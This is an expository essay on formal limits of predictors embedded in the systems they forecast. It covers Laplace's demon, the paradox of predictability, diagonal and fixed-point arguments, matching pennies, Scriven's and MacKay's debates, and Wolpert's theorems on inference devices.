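# Formal limits on predictors embedded in the systems they predict

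## What changes when the predictor is part of the system

An embedded predictor is physically part of the system it forecasts. For example, a central bank that publishes an inflation forecast is an embedded predictor because firms read the forecast and set their prices by it. Other examples are a poker player guessing what an opponent will do while the opponent does the same, and a computer simulating the room it is in. Philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists have proved limits on what such predictors can do. Better data and faster machines lift some of these limits, but others hold even for a predictor with unlimited computing power.

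Much of this work starts from a two-century-old picture of perfect prediction. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and that can calculate without limit. It would know the future with the same certainty as the past. Laplace thought that astronomy gave a feeble idea of such an intelligence and that the human mind would always be infinitely far from it. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace did not say whether the intelligence was made of the matter whose movements it calculated, and almost everything below depends on whether it was.

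### External and embedded predictors

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected when humans or other finite agents do the predicting, although the philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, show that determinism guarantees predictability for an external predictor, an imagined observer outside the universe whose forecasts have no effect on it, but not for a predictor embedded in the universe.

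Their argument needs only a few equations. Suppose a machine must print a 0 or a 1 today to forecast how a certain voter will vote in tomorrow's referendum. Let U₀ be the state of the universe beforehand, P the printed digit and A the vote. In a deterministic universe the laws fix both P and A, so P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) for some functions g and h. An external observer who makes a separate forecast P* must also satisfy P* = A. This is always possible because there are three equations for three unknowns, and the observer can work out A and set P* equal to it. The machine must instead satisfy P = A. But the laws already fix both P and A, so there are now three equations for two unknowns, and determinism does not ensure that the third holds. If the machine is going to print 0 and the voter is going to vote 1, the external observer can foresee both the vote and the machine's mistake.

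Embedded prediction still often works. In the 1750s the mathematician Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the path of Halley's comet, and the comet returned roughly when he had predicted. Clairaut's pen and paper also exerted a gravitational pull on the comet, but it was far too small to matter. Rummens and Cuypers call this a causal uncoupling of the forecast from its object. The uncoupling is never complete, and it is adequate only for some purposes.

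An embedded predictor is also limited in what it can know. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that no collection of past events, however large, fixes what happens next unless we add that these events are all there is, since something left out could still interfere. An embedded predictor is never in a position to add that, however many facts it gathers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Mary stays outdoors a little longer because the light of Sirius catches her eye. A month earlier, that light had not yet entered the solar system, so complete knowledge of the solar system then would not have been enough to predict her evening. Philosophers still disagree about which ability the embedded predictor fundamentally lacks. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, sorts the answers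 into three families: it cannot know the total state of the world, it cannot compute the consequences, or it cannot know the laws.

Being inside the system it predicts matters for a predictor in three ways. The most familiar is that the subjects of a forecast can react to it. A voter who reads a poll may stay at home, and an engineer can build a contrarian device that does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts it will do.

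Other predictors in the system can also predict what a predictor will do. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Uneasy Money, 2017) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this with a story in which Sherlock Holmes flees Professor Moriarty by train. Where Holmes should get off depends on where Moriarty expects him to get off, which depends on what Moriarty thinks Holmes expects. Morgenstern concluded that the idea of perfect foresight contradicts itself.

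The forecaster's own computation is also part of the world, so a complete forecast has to include it, whether or not anyone reacts to the forecast. A computer that calculates the state of its room an hour from now must also calculate what its own memory will contain then.

Stated this loosely, the point may seem trivial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told *Scientific American*, for the article *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, that it had always seemed pretty obvious that being part of the universe constrains one's predictions of it. He added that spelling out the assumptions is often useful. The limits differ in their assumptions, and some proofs need very few. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) derives limits on "inference devices", a formal model of anything that observes, predicts, remembers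 or controls. These limits hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects. Comparing such results requires a few tools from logic and game theory.

### The diagonal argument and the halting problem

A diagonal argument is a proof that takes any list of predictors and builds a case on which each one fails. Suppose four predictors each forecast the next digit, 0 or 1, of four different sequences.

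| | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Sequence 3 | Sequence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Predictor 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Actual next digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the bold diagonal with every digit swapped. Sequence 1 continues with the opposite of what Predictor 1 forecast for it, Sequence 2 with the opposite of what Predictor 2 forecast, and so on. Every predictor is therefore wrong at least once. Adding a fifth predictor would not help, because it would be wrong about a fifth sequence built the same way. The construction also works on an infinite list. Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

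The guarantee is also quite weak. Predictor 4 is right about three sequences out of four, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to do worse. The proof also requires only that such a bottom row exist. That row limits physical predictors only when something in the world produces it, such as a person or machine that obtains the forecasts and inverts them.

The same construction shows that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose that a program H always gave the right answer. One could then write a program q that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p would stop when run on its own text. If H returns "yes", q loops forever, and if H returns "no", q stops. When run on its own text, q would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. (In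 the table, the rows would be programs and the columns their texts, and q inverts the diagonal.) *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) shows that neither the problem nor this proof appears in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit for the proof. Turing proved closely related results, Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

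### Fixed points

A fixed point of a function f is a value x for which f(x) = x. In forecasting, it is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Suppose a radio station forecasts that x per cent of a town will go to the beach, and some listeners dislike crowds, so that 90 − x/2 per cent go. A forecast of 80 brings out only 50 per cent, and a forecast of 20 brings out 80. A forecast of 60 brings out 60, so 60 is the fixed point and the only forecast the station can broadcast without making it false.

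Rummens and Cuypers write the outcome as A = f(P) when it depends on the forecast P. A correct forecast requires P = A, so the embedded predictor must find a fixed point, a forecast that satisfies P = f(P). Every forecast is a fixed point if people always do what the forecaster announces, but none exists if they always do the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast. Rummens and Cuypers regard the solvable cases as exceptional. This view fits yes-or-no outcomes better than quantities like the turnout at the beach, which can settle somewhere in between.

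Fixed points also explain why the diagonal argument works. If F(i, j) is Predictor i's forecast of Sequence j, and α is the operation that swaps 0 and 1, then the bottom row of the table is g(j) = α(F(j, j)). If some predictor k had got the whole bottom row right, then F(k, k) = g(k) = α(F(k, k)), and α would have a fixed point. It has none, since swapping changes both digits. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, derives Cantor's theorem, the liar paradox and many other results from this scheme. The argument works for any set of two or more values, because some operation changes them all. The contradiction does not arise if every reaction that can occur has a fixed point.

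### Matching pennies

Game theory provides the tools for analyzing forecasters who forecast one another. In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins Odd's penny if the pennies match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. The table gives Even's payoff first.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
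| Even: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Even is in effect a predictor, who wins by guessing what Odd will do and loses to Odd when the guess is wrong. Holmes and Moriarty are in a similar position, and Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* credits their story with helping to create game theory.

A best response is the action that gives a player the best result, given a forecast of what the other will do. Against heads, Even's best response is heads and Odd's is tails. In any pair of definite choices, one player would do better by switching. If both show heads, Odd would switch to tails. Even would then switch to tails, Odd back to heads, and Even back to heads, which returns them to where they began.

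The circle stops once the players can use mixed strategies, which are choices made at random with fixed probabilities. If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even wins on average q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 by showing heads and 1 − 2q by showing tails. Even should therefore show heads if q is above one half and tails if it is below. At exactly one half, both give zero, and Even has nothing to exploit. The same calculation with the roles exchanged gives one half for Even too. A player who mixes fifty-fifty guarantees an expected payoff of zero, so no rational player need be consistently outwitted (Ohio State University lecture notes, *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*). People find it hard to mix this way. In laboratory versions of the game, they switch between heads and tails too often, and a practised opponent can guess their next move more than half the time.

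When both players in matching pennies choose heads or tails with equal probability, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that mixed strategies are allowed. The proof uses the rule that takes any combination of strategies to the best responses against it. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this rule, a combination that is among its own best responses, and a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that one exists. If players can only make definite choices, the rule for matching pennies runs in the circle described above and has no fixed point, just as swapping 0 and 1 has none. Allowing probabilities adds the fifty-fifty combination, which is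 a fixed point.

### Four meanings of "cannot predict"

In that equilibrium, Even can correctly forecast that Odd will play heads with probability one half, and the forecast stays correct if Odd hears it. But Even cannot predict which side Odd will play. "Cannot be predicted" can mean any of four things, and a proof of one is seldom a proof of the others.

In Even's situation, the predictor can predict the outcome, but *not with certainty*. It can give only correct probabilities. Chaotic systems such as the weather often limit forecasters to probabilities too, because small measurement errors grow.

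Diagonal arguments show that each embedded predictor fails in at least one case. Rummens and Cuypers observe that one failure per predictor is enough to refute the claim that an embedded predictor could foresee everything, and that different predictors may fail in different cases. Diagonal arguments alone don't show how often a predictor fails or whether those failures matter. The halting problem, for example, is unsolvable in the sense that no program can decide every case correctly, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop.

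A correct prediction is *not in time* if it arrives too late to be a forecast. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *Laplace's Demon* (2014), raised this possibility against a short published disproof of Laplace's demon, in which a person hears what the demon predicts for the evening and does something else. If predicting one day ahead takes longer than a day, the disproof fails because the person can't hear the prediction in time to defy it, but the demon is also useless. Lipton adds that even a method whose running time grows very slowly with the length of the forecast can be useless if the fixed part of that time is enormous.

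*Not even the probabilities* is the most severe of the four. Forecasters who cannot predict outcomes may still be calibrated, meaning that events they forecast at 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time, but in some situations even that is impossible. Suppose a mountain road jams whenever the morning bulletin puts the chance of a jam below 50 per cent, because everyone then drives, and stays clear whenever the bulletin puts it at 50 per cent or more. A bulletin of 10 per cent is wrong because a jam is then certain, a bulletin of 70 per cent is wrong because there will be no jam, and no other number is right either. Someone who hears the bulletin and keeps their own forecast private can predict the traffic perfectly.

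## Predictions that their subject can hear and defy

The bulletin about the mountain road fails because drivers hear it and act on it. Philosophers call the simplest version of this problem the paradox of predictability. A predictor tells a subject what the subject will do, and the subject does something else.

Rummens and Cuypers rebuild the paradox in a few lines of logic. At time t₀, someone asks a predictor to forecast whether a subject, which may be a person or a machine, will choose 0 or 1. The predictor must print its forecast P at a later time t₁, and the subject performs the action A later still, at t₂. The forecast is correct if P = A. Two further conditions create the paradox. The revelation condition is that the subject learns P before acting, and the contrarian condition is that a subject who learns P does the opposite. Together they give A = not-P, and combining this with P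 = A gives

P = not-P.

No digit satisfies this equation. If the predictor prints 0, the subject chooses 1, and if the predictor prints 1, the subject chooses 0.

A subject that defies predictions can be very simple. Ismael describes a box that flashes its green light when someone feeds it the prediction "red", and its red light when someone feeds it "green". A computer program needs only two lines, one that reads the prediction P and one that prints 1 − P. Both are deterministic contrarian devices, so anyone who knows the input can predict the output.

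Even a predictor with unlimited memory, unlimited computing power and perfectly precise measurements would fail, and Rummens and Cuypers grant theirs all three. Arguments from measurement error or finite memory show that a particular predictor can't predict some event, whereas here there is a single event that no possible predictor can predict. Foreseeing the reversal and reversing the forecast in advance doesn't help. Lewis and Richardson, in a short 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, call this a frequent first response and point out that however many times the predictor reverses its prediction, the subject defies the last one.

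### Knowing the answer without being able to give it

Rummens and Cuypers show that such a predictor can fail even if it lacks no information and the subject's choice is settled in advance. They add a rule that the predictor prints 0 by default if it finds no solution. Anyone can then work out that the predictor will print 0 at t₁ and the subject will choose 1 at t₂. The predictor can compute this too, but it cannot print 1, because the subject would then choose 0.

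The outcome is therefore predictable with certainty and in good time, but no predictor can write the correct digit on the slip of paper that the subject will read. A bystander who keeps quiet can correctly forecast a 1, and so can the predictor in a second, secret note.

### From MacKay's clockwork brain to Scriven's silent subject

The paradox grew out of a debate about free will. From the late 1950s onwards, the British brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that a person's choices would be open in an important sense even if the brain worked as mechanically as a clock. Takács sets out the steps of the argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. A computer takes the state of someone's brain, applies the laws of nature and derives a prediction. If the person reads the prediction, their brain changes, and the computer has to calculate again from a state that includes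 knowledge of the first prediction. MacKay concluded that human brain states remain "logically indeterminate" until the moment of choice.

MacKay's steps do not prove that much, because a changed brain may still make the same choice. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix a shed tomorrow, you see no good reason not to, and you help. The second calculation then gives the same answer as the first. MacKay's steps do show that a revealed forecast must allow for its own effects. This is the fixed-point condition P = f(P), and only a contrarian subject leaves it with no solution.

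MacKay also relied on an unusual idea of truth, in which a prediction is true only if it holds whether or not the subject hears and believes it. Peter Landsberg and D. A. Evans objected that this assumed what MacKay had set out to show. Rummens and Cuypers also credit Landsberg and Evans's 1970 paper, *Free will in a mechanistic universe?*, with the observation that a programmer could easily make a computer output 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. A system can therefore defy a prediction without having a brain or free will.

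The philosopher Michael Scriven had meanwhile found a version in which the predictor reveals nothing. It was already circulating in May 1963, when Patrick Suppes read a reply, *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964), at a philosophy meeting in Ohio. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) starts from published forecasts that defeat themselves, then points out that a prediction can defeat itself without being published. An insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover the car has revealed a prediction without stating it, and the driver may then take more care and prove the agent wrong. In Scriven's main case, the subject works out the prediction with no clue from the predictor.

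The proof has three conditions. First, the subject chooses rationally among two or more options and is physically capable of each. Second, the subject values surprising the predictor more than the difference between the best and worst options. For example, a diner who values fish at 10 and soup at 7 meets this condition if surprising a friend is worth 4, because an unexpected soup is worth 11 and an expected fish 10. Third, the subject has all the predictor's information and can calculate what it implies about the choice before making it.

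Suppose that this information correctly implied that the subject would choose the fish. The predictor would infer this, but the subject would know that and choose the soup, making the implication false. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction or none. This is worse for the predictor than a failed announcement because, as Scriven notes, a predictor whose announcements fail can still make correct predictions in secret, whereas here it can't make a correct prediction at all.

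Scriven contrasts his argument, which concerns what the predictor can infer, with Popper's 1950 arguments about what a computer can calculate and MacKay's about what the subject can believe. Scriven does not give up determinism. He holds that exact laws may explain every choice afterwards, even when nobody could have predicted it.

Rummens and Cuypers accept that Scriven's predictor cannot infer the choice, but they reject the claim that no information implies it, because information can logically imply more than a physical predictor can deduce from it. An external predictor could still derive the choice, and the subject could not defy it. An external forecast has no physical causes for the subject to trace, so the subject could work out the forecast only by working out its own action, A. To defy the forecast, the subject would have to make A equal to not-A.

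Scriven also argues that a subject can defy a predictor that gives only probabilities. If the predictor expects the subject to pick from the first half of the options r per cent of the time, the subject can do so 100 − r per cent of the time. But this rule has a fixed point, because a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. To falsify every such forecast, the subject would need a discontinuous rule, like that of the drivers on the mountain road.

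### The race to finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's proof assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the subject can both have enough computing power at once. The predictor has to work out what the subject will do, including any calculations the subject makes about the predictor, and the subject has to duplicate the predictor's calculation, including the part about the subject. So the more one of them can calculate, the more the other has to calculate. They call the assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

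Suppose that a predictor and its subject each need at least one more step of calculation than the other carries out. A predictor with 1,000 steps finishes its forecast of a subject with 900, and the subject cannot find out the forecast. A subject with 1,001 steps duplicates that predictor's work and defies the forecast. No pair of numbers allows both to finish. Lewis and Richardson compare the situation to an arms race, in which there may be no two levels of armament that satisfy both countries.

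Lewis and Richardson still accept part of Scriven's conclusion, that for every possible predictor there is some possible subject it cannot predict. They deny what Scriven wanted to show, that there is one subject whom no possible predictor can predict. Scriven could reply by imagining a subject who never runs out of time and puts off choosing until the calculation is done. But the predictor could be just as patient, in which case neither would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson do not grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

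Rummens and Cuypers answer that the race disappears once the forecast is due at a definite time. A predictor who may wait until the subject has no time left to react can always win, but this is hardly prediction. If the forecast is due at t₁, the subject has until t₂ to respond.

This answer is convincing when the subject hears the forecast. The two-line program needs almost no time to read a digit and invert it, even if the predictor spent a century on the calculation. Ismael makes the same point in causal terms, arguing that a predictor that has to hand over its prediction cannot get ahead of the device, however fast the predictor is. The answer is less convincing for Scriven's silent subject, who must still duplicate the entire calculation. No fixed interval is long enough for that if the predictor is fast enough.

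A predictor can also win by using information that the subject doesn't realize the predictor has. Scriven concedes this and concludes that, in wars and card games, someone who secretly acquires good information about an opponent should save it until the gain from using it is very large, because acting on it will show the opponent that it exists.

### Rival explanations

Philosophers agree that a perfect predictor cannot correctly forecast a working contrarian device that receives its forecast, but they disagree about why. Two simple cases help to compare their explanations. If someone else is going to feed a 0 into the two-line program, a forecaster who knows this can write 1 on a hidden slip and be right. If the same forecaster has to give the program the forecast as its input, the forecast will be wrong.

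Rummens and Cuypers attribute the difference to the prediction's physical effects, since the digit entered into the program affects it and the hidden slip does not. Scriven's silent subject is harder for them to explain because the forecast does not affect that subject either. They appeal to a shared causal history, in which the same earlier events lead the predictor to its forecast and allow the subject to work the forecast out. On their view, the action therefore still depends on the forecast in the sense that matters. Dorst objects that this describes the situation in which the paradox arises without explaining why a perfect predictor and a contrarian device cannot coexist in it.

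Ismael denies that determinism implies the possibility of a "natural oracle", a part of the universe that could predict all future events from its knowledge of the past. Ismael argues that no collection of facts includes the fact that nothing is missing, and also gives an argument from relativity. Suppose that a device acts one hour after the predictor announces its forecast. During that hour, light and other influences can reach the device from places so distant that no signal from them could have reached the predictor before the forecast. No predictor can therefore gather, in time for its forecast, all the information that determines what the device will do.

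Ismael argues that if complete information about the future were available, giving it to a device built to defy predictions would create a loop like the one in a time-travel paradox. In one such paradox, imagined by the philosopher John Earman, a rocket fires a probe into its own past unless a sensor has already detected the probe arriving. The rocket therefore fires the probe if and only if it does not fire it.

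This is a good reason not to expect perfect predictors, but it does not explain the two easy cases. Distant starlight makes no practical difference to a program that runs for a thousandth of a second on a desk. The forecaster is equally ignorant of the universe whether it hides its slip or feeds the digit in, yet it succeeds in the first case and fails in the second. Ismael explains that difference separately, by "interference" between a prediction and the event it concerns. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael gives the example of a computer that stores every known fact and is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no". It cannot answer truthfully, although any other computer could.

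Dorst has a further objection to the argument about natural oracles. A predictor might gather every fact about the universe at some moment, grow tired of searching and guess that nothing is missing. If the guess were right, the predictor would have correct information without strictly knowing that it was complete, and the contrarian device would still defeat the predictor. Dorst also imagines a universe laid out as a finite grid with labelled edges, which an inhabitant could survey from end to end.

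In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) used the puzzle to support a Humean view of the laws of nature. Ismael has since given up that solution, but Dorst defends it. On a Humean view, the laws summarise everything that ever happens rather than making it happen. If a predictor calculates the device's behaviour from what it takes to be the laws, and the device then does the opposite, that event is part of the history that the true laws summarise. So the predictor must have been using the wrong summary.

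Dorst argues that opponents of the Humean view have no such explanation. Suppose God wrote down all of history on a stone tablet at the beginning of time, and you dug it up in your garden. You read that the device will light up red, someone feeds "red" into it, and it lights up green. The only consistent account is that you misread the tablet, however carefully you checked it, and nobody can explain why. Laws that already exist and govern what happens would be like the tablet. Dorst acknowledges that the Humean solution works only if facts about the future do not exist yet.

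The default prediction weakens the case for this solution. In that case, the predictor can have the right laws, information and answer, and still print the wrong digit. If Dorst replied that the printed 0 is not its real prediction, then its real prediction is the 1 that it calculated but did not print, which is correct. By contrast, a predictor designed to print whatever it calculates must take its own printout into account, and no digit remains correct once printed. Neither failure shows that the predictor was wrong about the laws.

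Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, doubt that the puzzle requires a theory of physics or of laws. If I say both that I have correctly predicted you will eat eggs tomorrow and that you will choose not to when you hear this, I contradict myself, whether or not the universe is deterministic. Dorst accepts that there may be nothing more to say, but would still prefer an explanation if there is one.

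Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács reports and supports, bases his explanation on the halting problem. If the universe can run the procedure that produces a prediction, then a subject can run the same procedure on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts, as the program q did with H. A disembodied predictor that followed the same procedure would reach the same wrong answer. Rummens and Cuypers assume that an external predictor with perfect knowledge of the initial state and the laws can always calculate the action from them. Gijsbers treats this calculation as a procedure too, one that fails if a subject inside the universe can also run it. According to Takács, Rummens replied in 2024 that the halting problem is a formal construction with no bearing on physical agents.

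Gijsbers's explanation suits Scriven's silent subject very well, because hiding a forecast is useless against someone who can run a copy of the procedure that produced it. However, the halting proof sets no deadline, so q can wait as long as H takes, whereas a subject who must choose by noon may run out of time, as in Lewis and Richardson's race. The explanation is also more than the two-line program requires. That program contains no copy of the predictor, always stops, and can defy a forecast only if it receives it. The prediction's physical effect on the program is enough to explain that defiance.

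### What it takes to defy a forecast

To defy a forecast, someone has to learn it, whether by hearing it, inferring it from how the predictor behaves or calculating it. They also need the means and the time to make it false. They need not be the subject of the forecast. A comet cannot react to a prediction of its return, but Scriven notes that the prediction might prompt people to intercept and destroy the comet.

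The subject must also be inclined to defy the forecast, and many subjects are not. Scriven grants that people with compulsions, and rational people who mean well, often do what others openly predict they will do. Ismael thinks forecasters can all but ignore a forecast's interference with its outcome when they predict tides or Oscar winners. Such interference is much more disruptive in social life, since people act partly on what they think others expect, and anyone who wants to be disagreeable can defy a prediction they know about.

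Even a contrarian cannot defy every forecast. With two options, it can defy only one of two predictors who disagree. In general, Scriven observes, if each predictor names a different option, it can defy one fewer predictors than it has options. Vague forecasts are safer than exact ones. A predictor who says only that the subject will not choose option 37 out of 100 will probably be right, unless the subject wants to defy vague predictions too. Forecasts of quantities, such as the turnout at the beach, can also stay correct after the subjects hear them, because there may be a fixed point, a value that comes true when announced. The two-line program has no fixed point.

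## Wolpert's theorems on inference devices

The contrarian subjects of the last section defeat a forecast by learning it and acting against it. In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) showed that a predictor can fail even if nobody reacts to its forecasts. His proof relies on a definition of a predictor that contains almost no physics and also covers instruments that observe the present and memories that record the past.

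### Setups, conclusions and weak inference

Let U be the set of all complete histories of a universe that the laws of physics allow. One history u in U is the actual one, and every fact about the universe is a function of u. For example, one function gives the weather in Greenwich at noon, and another gives the word on a forecaster's screen at eleven.

An inference device is a pair of these functions. The setup function X gives the device's starting configuration, which includes its data, its program and the question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

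Suppose the device has to predict a function Γ, such as the weather at noon. Wolpert breaks this task into yes-or-no questions of the form "Does Γ have the value γ?", one for each possible value. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for each question, some setup x guarantees a correct answer. In symbols, for every γ there is an x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) = +1 if Γ(u) = γ and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

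Wolpert requires the ability to answer questions because correlation alone is not enough for knowledge. A rock on the Moon is warmer in sunlight than in shade, but it doesn't know whether the sun is shining because it can't answer questions about that.

Wolpert's smallest example has three histories. Γ = 1 means that the sky is cloudy at noon, and Γ = 2 means that it is clear.

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Sky Γ |
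|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | +1 (yes) | 1 (cloudy) |
| b | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 (cloudy) |
| c | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 (clear) |

To find out whether the sky will be cloudy, we choose setup 1, which leaves histories a and c. The device answers yes in a, where the sky is cloudy, and no in c, where it is clear, so both answers are correct. To find out whether the sky will be clear, we choose setup 2, which leaves only history b. The device answers no, which is correct because the sky is cloudy in b. The device therefore weakly infers Γ.

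It passes the second test trivially, because setup 2 never occurs under a clear sky. Weak inference even allows a device to infer the colour of the sky without ever answering yes, provided that for each colour it has a setup that occurs only when the sky is some other colour. The device also needs no information about which question it is answering. Wolpert deliberately made the definition this loose, because a device that fails an easy test also fails any harder test that includes it.

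### Every device fails on some question

Wolpert's first theorem is that for every device there is a function it does not infer. The proof lets Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. One of the two questions about Y is "Is your answer no?" The correct answer is yes when Y = −1 and no when Y = +1, so it is always −Y. The device's answer is Y. To be right, it would need

Y = −Y,

and neither +1 nor −1 satisfies this equation.

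A contrarian device leads to the same equation, but here nothing in the world has to defy the forecast, because the correct answer to the question is always the opposite of the inference device's answer. In the three-history table, the correct answers to "Is your answer no?" are no, yes and yes, and the device's answers are yes, no and no. The device is wrong in every history, so no choice of setup helps.

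A device may be unable to answer a question correctly even if the question doesn't mention the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic and a computer displays its answer at eleven o'clock. The laws of physics determine which states the universe could be in at noon if the screen showed "yes" at eleven. Call this set of states H. The question "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" sounds like ordinary physics, but the correct answer is yes exactly when the screen showed "no". The computer therefore gets it wrong, even if its programmer typed in the correct answer beforehand.

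Adding more predictors doesn't remove the limit either. Laplace could build a second demon to answer the question the first cannot, then a third, and finally an overseer that passes each question to the right demon. The overseer and its demons together are still one device, so there is some function they cannot infer.

The proof uses only the definition of a device, so it does not depend on chaos or quantum randomness. It assumes no limit on computing power or signal speed, and the theorem holds even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. Time does not appear in the definition, so the theorem also covers devices that answer after the event.

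Wolpert considers MacKay's earlier argument about the clockwork brain too informal and partly wrong. MacKay held that a prediction cannot take into account how learning it affects the subject. Wolpert replies that this is refuted by adaptive control theory, which engineers use to design systems that adjust to feedback. Wolpert's theorem does not depend on MacKay's claim.

### Alice and Bob

A second device can often answer the question that the first cannot. A bystander who sees the computer's screen at eleven knows whether the universe will be in H at noon. Wolpert's second theorem limits how far two devices can do this for each other. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion.

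Suppose someone asks Bob and Alice one question each at nine o'clock, and each must have a yes-or-no answer in mind at eleven. Bob's question is whether Alice is thinking "yes" at eleven, and Alice's is whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes" at eleven. There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Bob is | Alice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | no | wrong | right |
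| no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | right | wrong |

Exactly one of them is right in every row. They are in effect playing matching pennies, with Bob as Even and Alice as Odd.

The general proof follows the same lines. Suppose that Devices 1 and 2 infer each other. Device 1 must have a setup x₁ that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Device 2's answer yes?", so Y₁ = Y₂ in every history with that setup. Device 2 must have a setup x₂ that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Device 1's answer no?", so Y₂ = −Y₁ in every history with that one. In a history with both setups,

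Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁,

which is impossible.

The contradiction arises only if both setups can occur in the same history. Wolpert therefore assumes that the devices are *distinguishable*, meaning every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, so the choice of Bob's question does not restrict the choice of Alice's.

Two devices that are not distinguishable can infer each other. For example, a single switch could set the question for both. In position 1, each device is asked whether the other is answering yes, and in this universe the two always give the same answer. In position 2, each is asked whether the other is answering no, and they always give opposite answers. Both devices are then right in every history. They avoid Alice and Bob's problem because, unlike Alice and Bob, they are always asked the same question.

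Wolpert also illustrates the theorem with a grid. Each point holds a purple particle and a yellow one, and each particle's spin is up or down. The purple device's setup is a row and its conclusion is the purple spin at the actual point, while the yellow device's setup is a column and its conclusion is the yellow spin at that point. To infer the yellow device, the purple device needs one row where the two spins agree at every point and another where they differ at every point. To infer the purple device, the yellow device needs two such columns. But the row where the spins agree would cross the column where they differ, and the spins at the crossing would have to both agree and differ.

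### At most one device can infer all the others

In any set of devices where every pair is distinguishable, at most one device can infer all the others. If two devices could, they would infer each other, which the second theorem rules out.

Inference can still form a cycle. In the next table, Device 1 infers Device 2, Device 2 infers Device 3, and Device 3 infers Device 1. Each device has two setups, 0 and 1.

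| History | Setups of Devices 1, 2, 3 | Answers of Devices 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 0 | yes, yes, yes |
| b | 0, 1, 1 | yes, yes, no |
| c | 1, 0, 1 | no, yes, yes |
| d | 1, 1, 0 | yes, no, yes |

In setup 0, a device gives the same answer as the next one in the circle, so its answer correctly indicates whether the next one is answering yes. In setup 1, it gives the opposite answer, which correctly indicates whether the next one is answering no. Every pair of devices is distinguishable, but not every combination of the three setups can occur. The setups 0, 0, 1 are impossible because Device 1 would have to agree with Device 2, and Device 2 with Device 3, while Device 3 disagreed with Device 1. Wolpert proves that no circle of any length is possible among *mutually distinguishable* devices, whose setups can occur in every combination.

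### Strong inference

A weakly inferring device can answer questions about another device's conclusion, but not necessarily for every setup of that device. Simulation usually requires more, because people want to choose a machine's input and find out what it would do. Device 1 *strongly infers* Device 2 if, for every setup x₂ of Device 2 and either question about Device 2's conclusion, Device 1 has a setup that puts Device 2 in setup x₂ and guarantees a correct answer. This is Wolpert's counterpart of a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any other computer's program. Device 1 need not physically interfere with Device 2, because Wolpert lets Device 1's setup include the input that someone else gives to Device 2.

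No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose they could. Device 2 would then have some setup, s, that guarantees its conclusion is the opposite of Device 1's. Device 1 would have a setup that puts Device 2 in s and guarantees the two conclusions are the same. Whenever Device 1 was in that setup, the conclusions would be both the same and opposite, which is impossible. The proof doesn't require the devices to be distinguishable, because Device 1's setup already puts Device 2 in s.

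A chain of devices that each strongly infer the next can't loop back to the first device either. If Device 1 strongly infers Device 2 and Device 2 strongly infers Device 3, then Device 1 strongly infers Device 3. Any loop would therefore contain two devices that strongly infer each other, which is impossible.

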